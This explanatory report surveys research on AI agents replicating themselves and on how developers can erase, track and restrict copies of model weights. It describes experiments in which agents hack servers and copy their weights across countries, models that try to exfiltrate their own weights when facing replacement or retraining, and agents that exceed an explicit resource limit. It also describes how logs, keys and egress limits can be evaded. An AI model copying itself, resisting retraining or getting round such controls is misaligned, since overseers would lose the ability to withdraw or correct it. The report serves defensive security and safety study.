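The researchers first tested in stages whether a replica could make further copies, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They saved the exact state of a machine after a successful copy, started a new agent from that state and gave it another target. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

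These figures don't show that copies get worse with each generation. The weights are identical, the second and third stages used different websites, and the agents gained administrator rights in well over 90% of the runs in both stages. If the three rates applied to an unattended chain with one attempt per stage, the chance of completing it would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. The researchers instead started each new stage from a successful run.

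Their last experiment removed this help. They rented four machines from three providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine, without anyone intervening. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy ready to continue.

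Each machine had a new weakness and new login details, so the agent could not just repeat what had worked before. But the next machine was easy to find, because the researchers had configured each one so that the same name led to the next target. They report one successful chain but no success rate for such chains. If each copy had the 33% chance of success that this model had in the main test, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three copies.

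The agent moved among the four rented machines, across providers and countries, without trouble, but this can give the wrong impression of how easily an AI agent could spread across rented servers. It broke into machines on accounts the researchers had already opened and paid for, so no provider had to decide whether to accept an AI agent as a customer. The providers also had no reason to look for an intruder, because the intrusion was their customer's own experiment.

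### Objections from outside the laboratory

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, told *The Guardian* that rogue AI systems may soon be impossible to stop because they could spread to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who is much less alarmed. O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the research is valuable but expects the results to look far less frightening in a company network with "even a medium level of monitoring". Experts who spoke to Live Science noted that the researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at vulnerable systems.

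Air and colleagues concede most of this in their paper. Their targets had no website firewall, no limit on the number of requests and no intrusion detection, and real websites rarely expose credentials that give control of the whole server. They answer that their main contribution is to show what an agent could do after breaking in, which had not been demonstrated before, while other research already shows AI models improving at hacking.

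That answer works well on the question of weak security. An easy target inflates results on the first four milestones, but the last four would look much the same on a better-protected machine. The answer is weaker on O'Reilly's point about monitoring, because the activity that is easiest to detect comes after the break-in, when more than 100 GB leaves one machine and a GPU on another starts working. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect this in principle but argue that in practice it looks like ordinary AI work. They did not test this, since nobody was defending the machines.

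Ladish's forecast assumes thousands of reachable machines with suitable hardware, far more than the experiment provided. His colleagues think such machines are scarce enough to be the main bottleneck.

### Cheap devices in place of rented servers

If copies could run on household devices, suitable GPUs would be less of a bottleneck. Zhou and Freeman examined this possibility in October 2026. Their tests together cover most of the process, but no single model did all of it.

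In one test, the agent, running the small model Qwen3.5-9B, had to get an inference server working on nine types of unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists some of the machines, including small hobbyist boards, Apple computers, a PC with a gaming card and one of Google's AI chips. Ordinary malware works only on devices its author prepared it for, so this adaptability would be new.

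Zhou and Freeman also tested how fast a model would run on 15 Android TV boxes, which they bought for about $55 each. They divided Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, among the boxes. Each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The set cost about $825, roughly a month's rent for the single A100 that runs a model of similar size. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take 43 minutes.

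Splitting a model in this way also makes it fragile, because it can't produce anything unless all its layers are available. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, and there were no spares, all 15 would be online at once only 46% of the time. If one owner unplugged a television, the replica would stop until the system found another box.

The third test, the only one in which a model spread, used eight machines in Google's cloud that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, installed a working model on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. The devices had no password protection, and the researchers, quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, acknowledged that this makes the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

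GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it, and they did not make good use of the option to ask a larger model for help. According to Tom's Hardware, the models that can do the whole job are too large to fit on the devices.

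Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will close this gap by the end of 2026, but their prediction covers only the simplified test without passwords. A model that reached that level would still have to find and break into real devices. Many are badly protected. For example, the Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million, most of them Android TV boxes.

Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, and that by the fifth generation their success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. The weights did not change, so a population of identical models could get better at spreading without fine-tuning, provided that each copy passes on what it has learned.

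Although no cloud provider can switch off copies on household devices, an internet provider can cut off an infected customer. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures showing that when providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, 92% of infections were gone after 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. At a constant rate, 92% in 14 days means that infections halve about every 3.8 days. If copies doubled every three days before removals, their number would still double about every two weeks with quarantine, compared with about every five days without it. For a replicator as slow as the one Zhou and Freeman expect, ordinary measures could determine whether it spreads at all.

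### Whether models try to copy themselves

In all of these tests, the researchers asked for copies, so the results show whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would do so without being told to. Even in the Fudan study's "shutdown avoidance" scenario, the researchers had set the agent up to notice an impending shutdown and replicate in response. Whether a model would copy itself unprompted matters a great deal if the worry is an agent acting alone, but little if a person has launched the agent to make copies.

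The best-known early evidence comes from *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024), in which some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues found something similar in the same month. In that study, according to Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

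The model often tried to copy itself when the researchers deliberately gave it both a motive and an easy opportunity, and it almost never tried otherwise. The higher rate is therefore not an estimate of how often it would try in normal use.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested for replication in tasks closer to everyday work. It gave 21 models control of a service running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. In one scenario, the number of users rose sharply and the model had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds. The instructions did not mention replication, but the model could start more copies of its service to share the load. Each model had ten trials.

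Starting some copies was the correct solution here, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often an agent started more than the task required, which they called the overuse rate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both solved the problem in all ten trials, so a test of ability alone would have given them the same score. However, Qwen started 66 copies in total and exceeded the required number in every trial, while Claude started 20 and never exceeded it.

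They then combined the measures into a risk score:

risk = replication success rate × (0.5 × overuse rate + 0.5 × scaled number of copies)

The scaled number runs from 0 to 1, rises with the total number of copies the model made in its ten trials, and can largely determine the result. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each overshot in one trial, but GPT-4o made 38 copies in total and scored 0.55, while DeepSeek-V3 made 20 and scored 0.10. A single trial with an unusually large number of copies probably accounts for most of that difference.

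Zhang and colleagues report that over half of the models showed a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication", but their test doesn't support wording that strong. They define self-replication as copying weights, code and software to other machines without supervision. In the load-balancing scenario, the agent issued one command that told Kubernetes to run more copies of a service the agent had permission to manage. Starting seven copies when three would do is wasteful, and could be expensive on a metered cloud account. But the owner can still reach every copy and can remove them all with the same command.

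The results on conflicting instructions are more troubling, although they cover only four models. When the instructions forbade the agent to use more of the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from making them in nine trials to two. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials anyway, and Qwen3-32B in nine. Both were still trying to fix the service, so they may have given that instruction priority over the limit on resources. Even so, an agent that makes copies against an explicit instruction is a problem for its owner.

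Zhang and colleagues also conclude that pressure to survive may trigger aggressive replication, but in the load-balancing task all four models made fewer copies when a threat of shutdown was added. They also conclude that models overshoot less when they reason before acting. Qwen3-8B overshot in five of ten trials with reasoning and seven of ten without, and Qwen3-32B in eight and ten. Differences this small could easily be chance.

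AISI has also looked for unprompted copying. When it introduced RepliBench, it suggested that models might be limited more by ability than by motivation. Their ability has since grown enormously, yet AISI still reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to late 2025, as Air and colleagues note. This is evidence against the idea that models would try to copy themselves once they were able. It is weaker evidence about newer models, particularly because AISI had seen some models correctly identify their environment as a simulation.

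Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves, but they expect that to change. Developers are training models to pursue longer tasks with less supervision, and an agent with a long task does better if it keeps running, has more resources and is harder to switch off. This argument, which predates language models, gives a reason to expect models to copy themselves as a means to some other end. Only repeated tests of new models can settle whether training produces that behaviour, and the tests so far have mostly measured whether a model can make copies when told to.

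## Erasing stored weights and destroying their encryption keys

A developer can erase stored weights by deleting the files, or by encrypting them from the start and later destroying the key. Deletion can take months and misses any copy that nobody has listed. Destroying a key can make many copies unreadable at once, including forgotten ones, but it has no effect on decrypted copies, such as the weights loaded on running servers.

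### What a delete command leaves behind

According to Google Cloud (2024), Google aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a customer's request, and a recovery period of up to 30 days may follow in case the customer made a mistake. Removing the data from Google's production servers generally takes about two months from the request. Deleted data can remain for up to six months in backups of whole systems, which Google keeps for a fixed time and then overwrites. Google commits to completing the deletion within 180 days. If a developer deletes a model on 1 January, a backup could still contain it in late June.

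In most of its products, Google marks the space that held deleted data as free, then overwrites it over time. In Cloud Storage, the service that provides buckets, it also destroys the data's encryption keys, so the data becomes unreadable before anything overwrites it. Google may also destroy the keys for data in its backups.

This process covers the file that the customer deleted and Google's redundant copies of it, which may be in several data centres. It does not cover separate copies that the customer or the customer's software made. The table lists places where weights can remain after an operator deletes the original file from a bucket.

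| Remaining copy | Effect of deleting the original | How long the copy can last |
|---|---|---|
| Google's redundant copies | Google deletes them too | About two months |
| Google's own backups | They expire on a fixed cycle | Up to 180 days |
| A separate bucket or disk in another region | None | Until the customer deletes it |
| An old version of the file | None | Until the customer, or a rule the customer has set, deletes it |
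| A snapshot | None | Until the customer deletes it |
| A container image that includes the weights | None | Until someone deletes it from the image store and from every machine that downloaded it |
| A file on a server's local disk | None | Until someone erases or overwrites it |
| Weights in GPU memory | None | Until the inference server stops |

Weinmeister recommends versioned buckets, but an ordinary delete command in one only hides the file and keeps it as an old version, which is easy to overlook.

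Deleting a leftover copy starts the provider's deletion process again. If an operator finds and deletes a forgotten snapshot in March, traces of it could stay in Google's backups until September.

An operator can shut down the whole project, Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources, instead of searching through separate services. Google then signals every product that holds data for the project and waits for each to confirm, repeating the signal if necessary. This is thorough within that project, but it also removes everything else there and does not reach copies in other projects or with other providers.

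### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes widely used guidance on erasing data. The second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It defines sanitization as a process that makes access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. For the weights of a leading model, that could be a foreign state with its own laboratory.

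The guidance describes three methods. Clearing overwrites every storage location that a user can reach with ordinary read and write commands, which protects against recovery attempts that use the same commands. Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging and makes the device unusable, for example by melting or burning it.

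Clearing can fail on flash storage, which most fast disks now use. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space, of which the user can address only 900 GB. The drive uses the extra space to last longer and run faster, and it may put user data anywhere in the full 1,024 GB. An operator who overwrites all 900 GB could therefore leave up to 124 GB untouched. This space could hold the whole 122 GB model from the earlier example, although it would more likely hold fragments.

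Overwriting a disk many times does not solve this problem. Some organisations used to make as many as 39 passes, but the draft advises against this because it adds very little protection. The draft recommends purging or destroying the device instead.

### Why a tenant depends on the provider

A cloud customer cannot use most of these methods. Its "disk" is a service that runs on physical drives it cannot see, so it cannot send those drives a purge command or incinerate them. For such storage, the draft excludes destruction and states that cryptographic erase "may be the only viable option" for purging. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, goes further in its summary of the final text and calls cryptographic erase the only viable method for virtual storage.

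The provider cannot destroy a drive for one customer, because the drive may also hold other customers' data. If that customer's data has its own encryption key, the provider can erase the data by destroying the key.

This dependence also makes it hard for a customer to document an erasure. The draft recommends a certificate for each device, with its manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the signature of the person who checked the result. A cloud customer would not normally know these details. In a 2024 post on a Google Cloud security forum, *Certificate of Sanitization in the Cloud*, a user whose own customer had asked for such a certificate wrote that they had "hit a wall".

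Customers instead have to rely on the provider's account of what it does. Google tracks its drives with barcodes. When it retires one, staff overwrite it with zeros and check in several steps that no data is left. They crush or shred any drive they cannot erase. Shredding looks weak for valuable weights under the new guidance, which recommends it only for the least sensitive data because even a small piece of a modern drive can hold a lot. Google also encrypts its drives, so a fragment should be unreadable without the key.

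### Conditions for cryptographic erase

Cryptographic erase destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data, called ciphertext, where it is. On a drive that encrypts everything it stores, this usually takes a fraction of a second. Anyone who finds the ciphertext has to guess the key or break the cipher, whichever is easier:

effort to recover the data = the smaller of (strength of the key, strength of the cipher)

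According to BitRaser, the final text requires a strength of at least 128 bits. An attacker would have to try about 2¹²⁷ keys on average, which would take more than five trillion years at a billion billion guesses per second. A sound cipher is therefore unlikely to be the weak point.

Mistakes in handling the data and keys are more likely. The draft warns against relying on cryptographic erase if an operator turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, because unencrypted data may remain on the device. This could easily happen with weights. For example, training software might save checkpoints to an unencrypted temporary disk before someone moves the chosen one to an encrypted bucket.

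The operator also has to destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup or in escrow (held by another party for safekeeping). Often a second key encrypts the first. In that case, destroying the second key works if both it and its cipher are strong enough and nobody has kept an unencrypted copy of the first.

Cloud key management services keep keys outside the storage device. According to the announcement of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the final text lets organisations use more types of keys for cryptographic erase and clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. BitRaser says the final text also calls for a detailed record of each operation, including the encryption settings, how the operator handled the keys and any errors.

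Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive data is, and their guidance does not cover how to find it. That assumption seldom holds for a widely deployed model, so an operator who follows every rule for the copies it knows about can still miss others.

### Verification and validation

The draft guidance distinguishes verification, which checks whether an erasing step finished properly, from validation, which decides whether the step got rid of the data. In one of its examples, a shredder runs without a fault but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organisation accepts. In another, someone applies a strong magnetic field to a solid-state drive, which is unlikely to erase it because the drive does not store data magnetically.

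A device can also report success when the erasure may be incomplete. The draft includes a sample statement for a fictional hard drive. If the drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. An operator who reads only the report would not know that part of the old key might remain in the damaged area.

When an operator erases a model by destroying a key in a key management service, verification is easy. AWS writes a log entry when the customer schedules the deletion and another when it deletes the key.

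Validation is harder, because the encrypted files look the same whether every copy of the key is gone or someone still has one. The draft doesn't require organisations to sample a disk's contents after purging it, and in this case sampling would reveal little.

The operator has to find out whether all the weights were encrypted from the start, where copies of the key might be, and whether anyone has the weights in another form. The draft says that one reason to doubt an erasure is that its scope may have been too narrow. It also notes that certificates can show which devices an organisation has erased, but not whether it has erased all the devices it should have.

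### How one key can control many files

Cloud services usually encrypt data with two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. AWS and AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* describe how this works for a disk attached to a rented machine:

1. The operator creates an encrypted disk and chooses a master key in the key management service.
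2. The service generates a new data key for that disk and encrypts it under the master key.
3. AWS stores the encrypted data key with the disk.
4. When the operator attaches the disk to a machine, AWS asks the service to decrypt the data key.
5. Hardware beneath the rented machine uses the decrypted data key to encrypt everything the machine writes to the disk and decrypt everything it reads. It keeps the data key in memory until the operator detaches the disk.

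If W stands for the weights, D for the data key and M for the master key, the disk holds two things:

stored on the disk = W encrypted under D, and D encrypted under M

Without the master key, nobody can recover the data key from what is on the disk, and without the data key, nobody can recover the weights. The same holds for every other disk whose data key depends on that master key. Destroying a 256-bit master key, which is only 32 bytes long, can therefore make thousands of files unreadable.

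If every copy depends on one master key, destroying that key makes all of them unreadable, including any that have been forgotten, so the developer does not have to find each one. Destroying the data keys instead would require finding every copy, because each copy of a disk carries its own copy of the encrypted data key.

Envelope encryption does not protect the weights from a program that has permission to read them. The hardware decrypts the data as it leaves the disk, so an agent that can open the files on a serving machine can read the unencrypted weights. If it sends them to another server, the new copy can be used without any of the developer's keys.

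### The waiting period before a key is gone

AWS destroys a master key only after a waiting period, which the customer can set at 7 to 30 days. The default is 30 days. The deletion may happen up to 24 hours later than scheduled, and the customer can cancel it until then.

AWS imposes this delay because deletion is irreversible, and a customer who destroys the wrong key can lose every file that depends on it. Those files are also hard to identify, because AWS keeps no record of how much data a key has encrypted. Before a customer schedules a deletion, AWS's console shows when each key was last used and warns about recent use. During the waiting period, the customer can set an alarm that goes off if a person or program tries to use the key, which may reveal a forgotten service that still relies on it.

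The key stops working almost as soon as the customer schedules its deletion, so the weights are unavailable during the waiting period and nobody can attach another disk that depends on the key. Disabling the key has the same immediate effect and is easier to reverse. But as long as the key exists, anyone with the right permissions can make it usable again, possibly including an intruder or an agent that has obtained an administrator's password.

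Deleting a master key that works in several regions takes longer. Such a key consists of a primary key and replica keys, and AWS starts the primary's waiting period only after it has deleted the last replica. The whole process takes at least 14 days, or 60 with the default settings. Deleting only a replica key does not erase anything for good, since the customer can recreate the replica from the primary.

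Keys can have backups too. Some customers keep their master keys in a cluster of hardware security modules, which are machines designed to store keys safely. When a customer deletes a key, AWS tries to remove it from the cluster but not from the cluster's backups. A new cluster built from one of those backups might contain the key, so the customer has to delete every backup that could include it. Customers can also keep keys in a system outside AWS, and deleting the AWS entry for an external key doesn't affect the key itself.

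If a customer imported its key material into AWS and deletes only that material, it can restore the key later by importing the same material again. To erase the data, it has to delete the AWS key itself. AWS states that for ordinary symmetric encryption, the data then can't be recovered even if the customer still has the material, because the service ties each ciphertext to the particular key entry that encrypted it.

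AWS customers can schedule deletion only for keys they manage themselves, not for keys that AWS owns or manages. A developer that stored its weights under one of AWS's keys cannot order a cryptographic erase and has to delete the files instead. Closing the AWS account makes the customer's keys inaccessible, but AWS doesn't describe this as deleting them. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to understand their options for purging sensitive data before they put it in cloud storage.

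### One master key and 206 copies

Suppose a developer keeps a model in three regions and has two snapshots of it. All five copies are encrypted, and their data keys depend on one master key that works in all three regions. The developer also serves the model from 200 machines, which hold the decrypted weights in GPU memory. Earlier, an engineer copied the weights to another account for a test and re-encrypted them under that account's master key. This makes 206 copies in total. The developer then destroys its master key.

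| Copies | Number | Effect of destroying the master key | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional replicas | 3 | Unreadable | Delete the encrypted files as a precaution |
| Snapshots | 2 | Unreadable | Delete them as a precaution |
| Serving machines | 200 | None while they keep running | Stop every server and erase any local files |
| Copy in the other account | 1 | None | Destroy that account's key or delete the copy |

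Destroying the key has disposed of five copies, or about 2.4% of the total, and users may not notice any change. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains why an encrypted disk continues to work on a running machine. The hardware already has the decrypted data key, so it doesn't need the master key again until someone detaches the disk and tries to reattach it. Once the machine has loaded the weights into GPU memory, they no longer depend on the disk.

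The developer would do better to disable the master key before stopping any servers, and to destroy the key later. Software that automatically replaces failed machines might start new ones when the servers stop, but with the key disabled, a new machine cannot load the weights from an encrypted disk.

The developer next stops all 200 inference servers and shuts down the machines, which clears the GPU memory. Detaching the disks removes the data keys from the hardware. The machines are all in the developer's account, so it can stop them with a short script, but it should check that each one has shut down. If each shutdown had an independent 99% chance of working, there would be only a 13% chance that all 200 worked.

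Some of the machines may also have the weights on a local disk or in a container image. If those files are unencrypted, destroying a key won't make them unreadable. The developer can overwrite them, but flash drives can keep old data in hidden space, so the developer still depends on the provider to erase or destroy the hardware properly.

Finding the engineer's copy requires records. The engineer had to read the original weights to make it. If that meant attaching an encrypted disk, the key management service had to decrypt a data key, and the search can start from the log entry for that request. An alarm on the old master key during the waiting period would not reveal the copy, because the copy now depends on a different key.

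If the developer controls the other account, it can destroy the master key there, after checking that no server is running the model from this copy and that no unencrypted copies of it exist. If someone else controls the account, the developer needs help from that person, the provider or a court. It would need the same help to erase a replica that an agent had set up on a rented server, because the replica's files might be unencrypted, or encrypted under a key that the developer never had.

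Once the developer has dealt with the other copies, it can schedule the deletion of its own master key. Permanent deletion takes at least 14 days because the key works in several regions, but the five stored copies have been unreadable since the developer disabled the key.

### Data keys that survive

Even those five copies are safe only if nobody has kept a decrypted data key. Anyone with that key and the matching encrypted file can read the weights even after the master key is destroyed.

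The damage depends on how many copies share the data key. AWS generates a separate data key for each new encrypted disk, so a key from one region would not normally decrypt an independently encrypted disk in another. But if both snapshots came from the same regional disk and use its data key, whoever kept that key could decrypt three of the five copies.

A program on a rented machine would have trouble stealing the data key for an AWS disk, because the decrypted key stays in the underlying hardware. But a program that does its own encryption receives the decrypted data key directly, and could write it to a log file or send it to another server. A 122 GB model is almost four billion times larger than a 256-bit data key, so a limit on outgoing data could stop the weights and still let the key through. A key management service can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to machines that prove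 which software they are running.

The developer should therefore delete the ciphertext as well as the master key, since a data key is useless without a file to decrypt. Deleting files takes longer than destroying keys. On Google Cloud, for instance, encrypted data could remain in a backup for up to six months. The backup is harmless unless someone obtains both it and a surviving key.

If the ciphertext has already left the developer's account together with its unencrypted data key, that copy can still be decrypted after the developer destroys the master key. The developer can re-encrypt its own files under a new key, but this does not affect the copy.

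## Controlling and recording who can copy the weights

A developer can only withdraw the copies it knows about or still controls. Long before a withdrawal, it has to limit who can copy the weights, record each copy, and restrict how fast data can leave its systems. Otherwise, it can easily miss a copy like the one the engineer made for a test in the previous example.

### RAND's security levels

Several later standards build on the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. One is to find an additional, less secure copy, so a developer that guards its production servers well may still lose the model through an unmonitored research machine.

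RAND then set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The table lists some of the rules that affect copying. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rules on copies and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The developer logs which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops. The developer blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them |
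| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights stay in a few centrally managed places. Employees cannot simply make another copy |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Weights stay in physically separate systems, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside |

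The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most if the developer later has to withdraw the model. At SL2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server, and the developer has to search for that copy. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve a fixed number of full copies, and the developer records each one. These records can serve as an inventory, which is likely to be more complete than a list that staff have to remember to update.

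RAND also suggests limits on the number of people. At SL3, up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each person with access has an independent probability q of leaking the weights, or losing control of their account, in a given year. With n people:

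probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, the probability is about 63% for 1,000 people and 2% for 20. This value of q is invented, and one phishing campaign could catch many people at once, but the probability would be lower for the smaller group at any plausible value of q.

RAND's experts disagreed about how strictly to limit access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access hinders research in particular, because many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internal workings need full access to the weights. A developer can reduce this problem by letting researchers send inputs to the model and receive results without reading the weights themselves.

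As one of its SL4 measures, RAND recommends equipping the protected system with software that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. If the software succeeds, the developer has found a security hole that an agent or intruder could have used.

### How far developers have got

In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for models under its ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and company machines run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, although it called these limits "preliminary". This is the company's own account, and the number of controls is a poor guide to how well they work.

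RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for the third security level and estimates that an organisation could introduce them in six to twelve months. A developer that starts from a lower level may therefore need up to a year to protect its weights against criminals and its own staff.

The fifth level is further away. RAND considered it unachievable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard for it. The standard gives engineers a target, but it isn't evidence that anyone has reached the fifth level.

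According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the parameters of an unreleased model, and to prevent copying to devices they do not manage. Developers that sign the code are to maintain their protections until they publish the parameters or securely delete them.

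The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, so a signatory might have no registry for an older model that it later wants to withdraw.

A registry is only useful if it includes the copies that software makes. An entry for the main bucket does not cover the caches, snapshots and local disks that hold the same weights. To track those copies, the deployment software would have to add an entry whenever it copies the weights and remove the entry only after it has erased the copy.

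Even a complete registry of files leaves out what people know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Even after a developer erases every copy of a model, someone who knows those methods and has enough data and computing power could still train a similar one.

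### What access logs record

An access log shows who read, copied or decrypted a file, and when. Even RAND's lowest security level includes such a log, but cloud services do not record everything a developer would need unless the developer configures them to.

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records administrative actions by default, such as creating a disk, sharing a snapshot with another account, or using a master key to decrypt a data key. It does not record downloads of individual files from a bucket by default. The customer has to turn on this logging and pay for it, partly because a busy bucket may receive millions of requests. Google Cloud likewise always logs administrative actions, but for most services the customer has to turn on the log of who read the data.

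| Event on AWS | Recorded by default? | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shares a snapshot with another account | Yes | What the other account does with the weights |
| A machine attaches an encrypted disk, which requires a decrypted data key | Yes | Which files the machine then reads |
| A program downloads the weights from a bucket | No | Where the program sends them next |
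| A program on a rented machine sends the weights to an outside server | No | Network records, if turned on, show addresses and volume but not content |

The way a developer stores its weights therefore affects what it can find out later. If each server downloads the weights from a bucket, and the developer has turned on the right log, that log records every download. If the servers read the weights from an attached disk, AWS records the attachment but not each time a program on the machine reads the files. Only software on the machine could record those reads, and an intruder with administrator rights could switch it off.

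The default logs also expire. AWS lets customers look up the past 90 days of administrative actions, but they must arrange storage to keep records longer. Google keeps administrative logs for 400 days, but keeps logs of data access for only 30 days unless the customer extends them. If an engineer shares a snapshot in March and the developer withdraws the model in December, AWS's default record of the sharing will have expired in June. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders often stay in a system undetected for years, so the developer should keep these logs for as long as the model exists and for some time afterwards.

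An intruder may also try to alter the logs. At SL2, RAND requires a log that programs can add to but not edit. On AWS, a customer can store logs under a lock that stops anyone from deleting them before a set date, and can have AWS sign a fingerprint of each log file so that an auditor can detect changes. Neither measure stops an administrator from turning off future logging, although CloudTrail normally records that action too. At SL4, RAND recommends sending the logs to a separate network through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Even an agent that controlled every machine on the sending side could not change logs it had already sent.

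Even a complete and unaltered log doesn't show why a serving machine downloaded the weights. The entry looks the same whether the machine is about to answer customers' questions or an agent on it is about to send the files abroad. If the agent uses the serving program's permissions, the download will be logged under the serving program's name.

The developer can learn more by comparing the log with its own plans. If it started ten servers on a given day and each should have downloaded the weights once, an eleventh download needs an explanation. If network records also show about 120 GB going from the machine that made the extra download to an unfamiliar address, the developer has strong evidence of a copy and knows where to start looking. Without the network records, it knows only that someone could have made a copy. The developer's logs will not show what happens to the files after they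 reach a machine outside its control.

Decoys can reduce some of this uncertainty. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use and setting an alarm for any attempt to open it. Opening the decoy is almost never innocent, whereas reading the real weights usually is. Many experts still consider decoys ineffective, and an agent that already knows where the real weights are has no reason to touch one.

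### How fast weights can leave

Logs help a developer find a copy after someone has made it. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, can stop the copying or make it very slow. The time needed to send a file is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The formula includes an 8 because a byte has eight bits. The table applies the formula to four sets of weights, assuming that each transfer runs at full speed without interruption.

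| Weights | 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model reduced from 16 bits to 4 | 3.3 minutes | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| The 119 GB that Air and colleagues' agents moved | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 11 days |
| Qwen3.6-27B at half a byte per parameter | 11 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 30 hours |

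Limiting outbound transfers to one megabit per second gives the developer weeks or months to notice that a very large model is being copied out. At data-centre speeds, the copying can finish before anyone has read the alert. These limits work less well for small models, and RAND warns that they may become impractical if small models become dangerous enough to need protection.

RAND suggests much tighter limits than a megabit per second. For SL4, it gives the example of hardware that limits all outgoing data to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, this is 50 GB a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second, so sending the whole model would take 20 years. An agent with administrator rights on every machine inside the network couldn't raise the limit, because it is set by the hardware, for instance by a deliberately slow cable.

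But a thief may not need the whole model. RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker will take a four-bit version, which would cut the 20 years to five. Some models also consist of many partly separate sections, called experts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit version would take 15 months. RAND therefore recommends that developers treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are when setting a limit.

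The limit also has to apply to all accounts combined. For SL3, RAND suggests that researchers who run their own code on the weights could each receive a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a 1 TB model, but 50 accounts together could take it in 20 months, or its four-bit version in five. Fifty full quotas come to 600 GB a year, which is 60% of the model and far above the 1% that RAND gives as an example of a total limit. An agent that has taken over many accounts could copy the model this way unless the developer also enforces the total limit.

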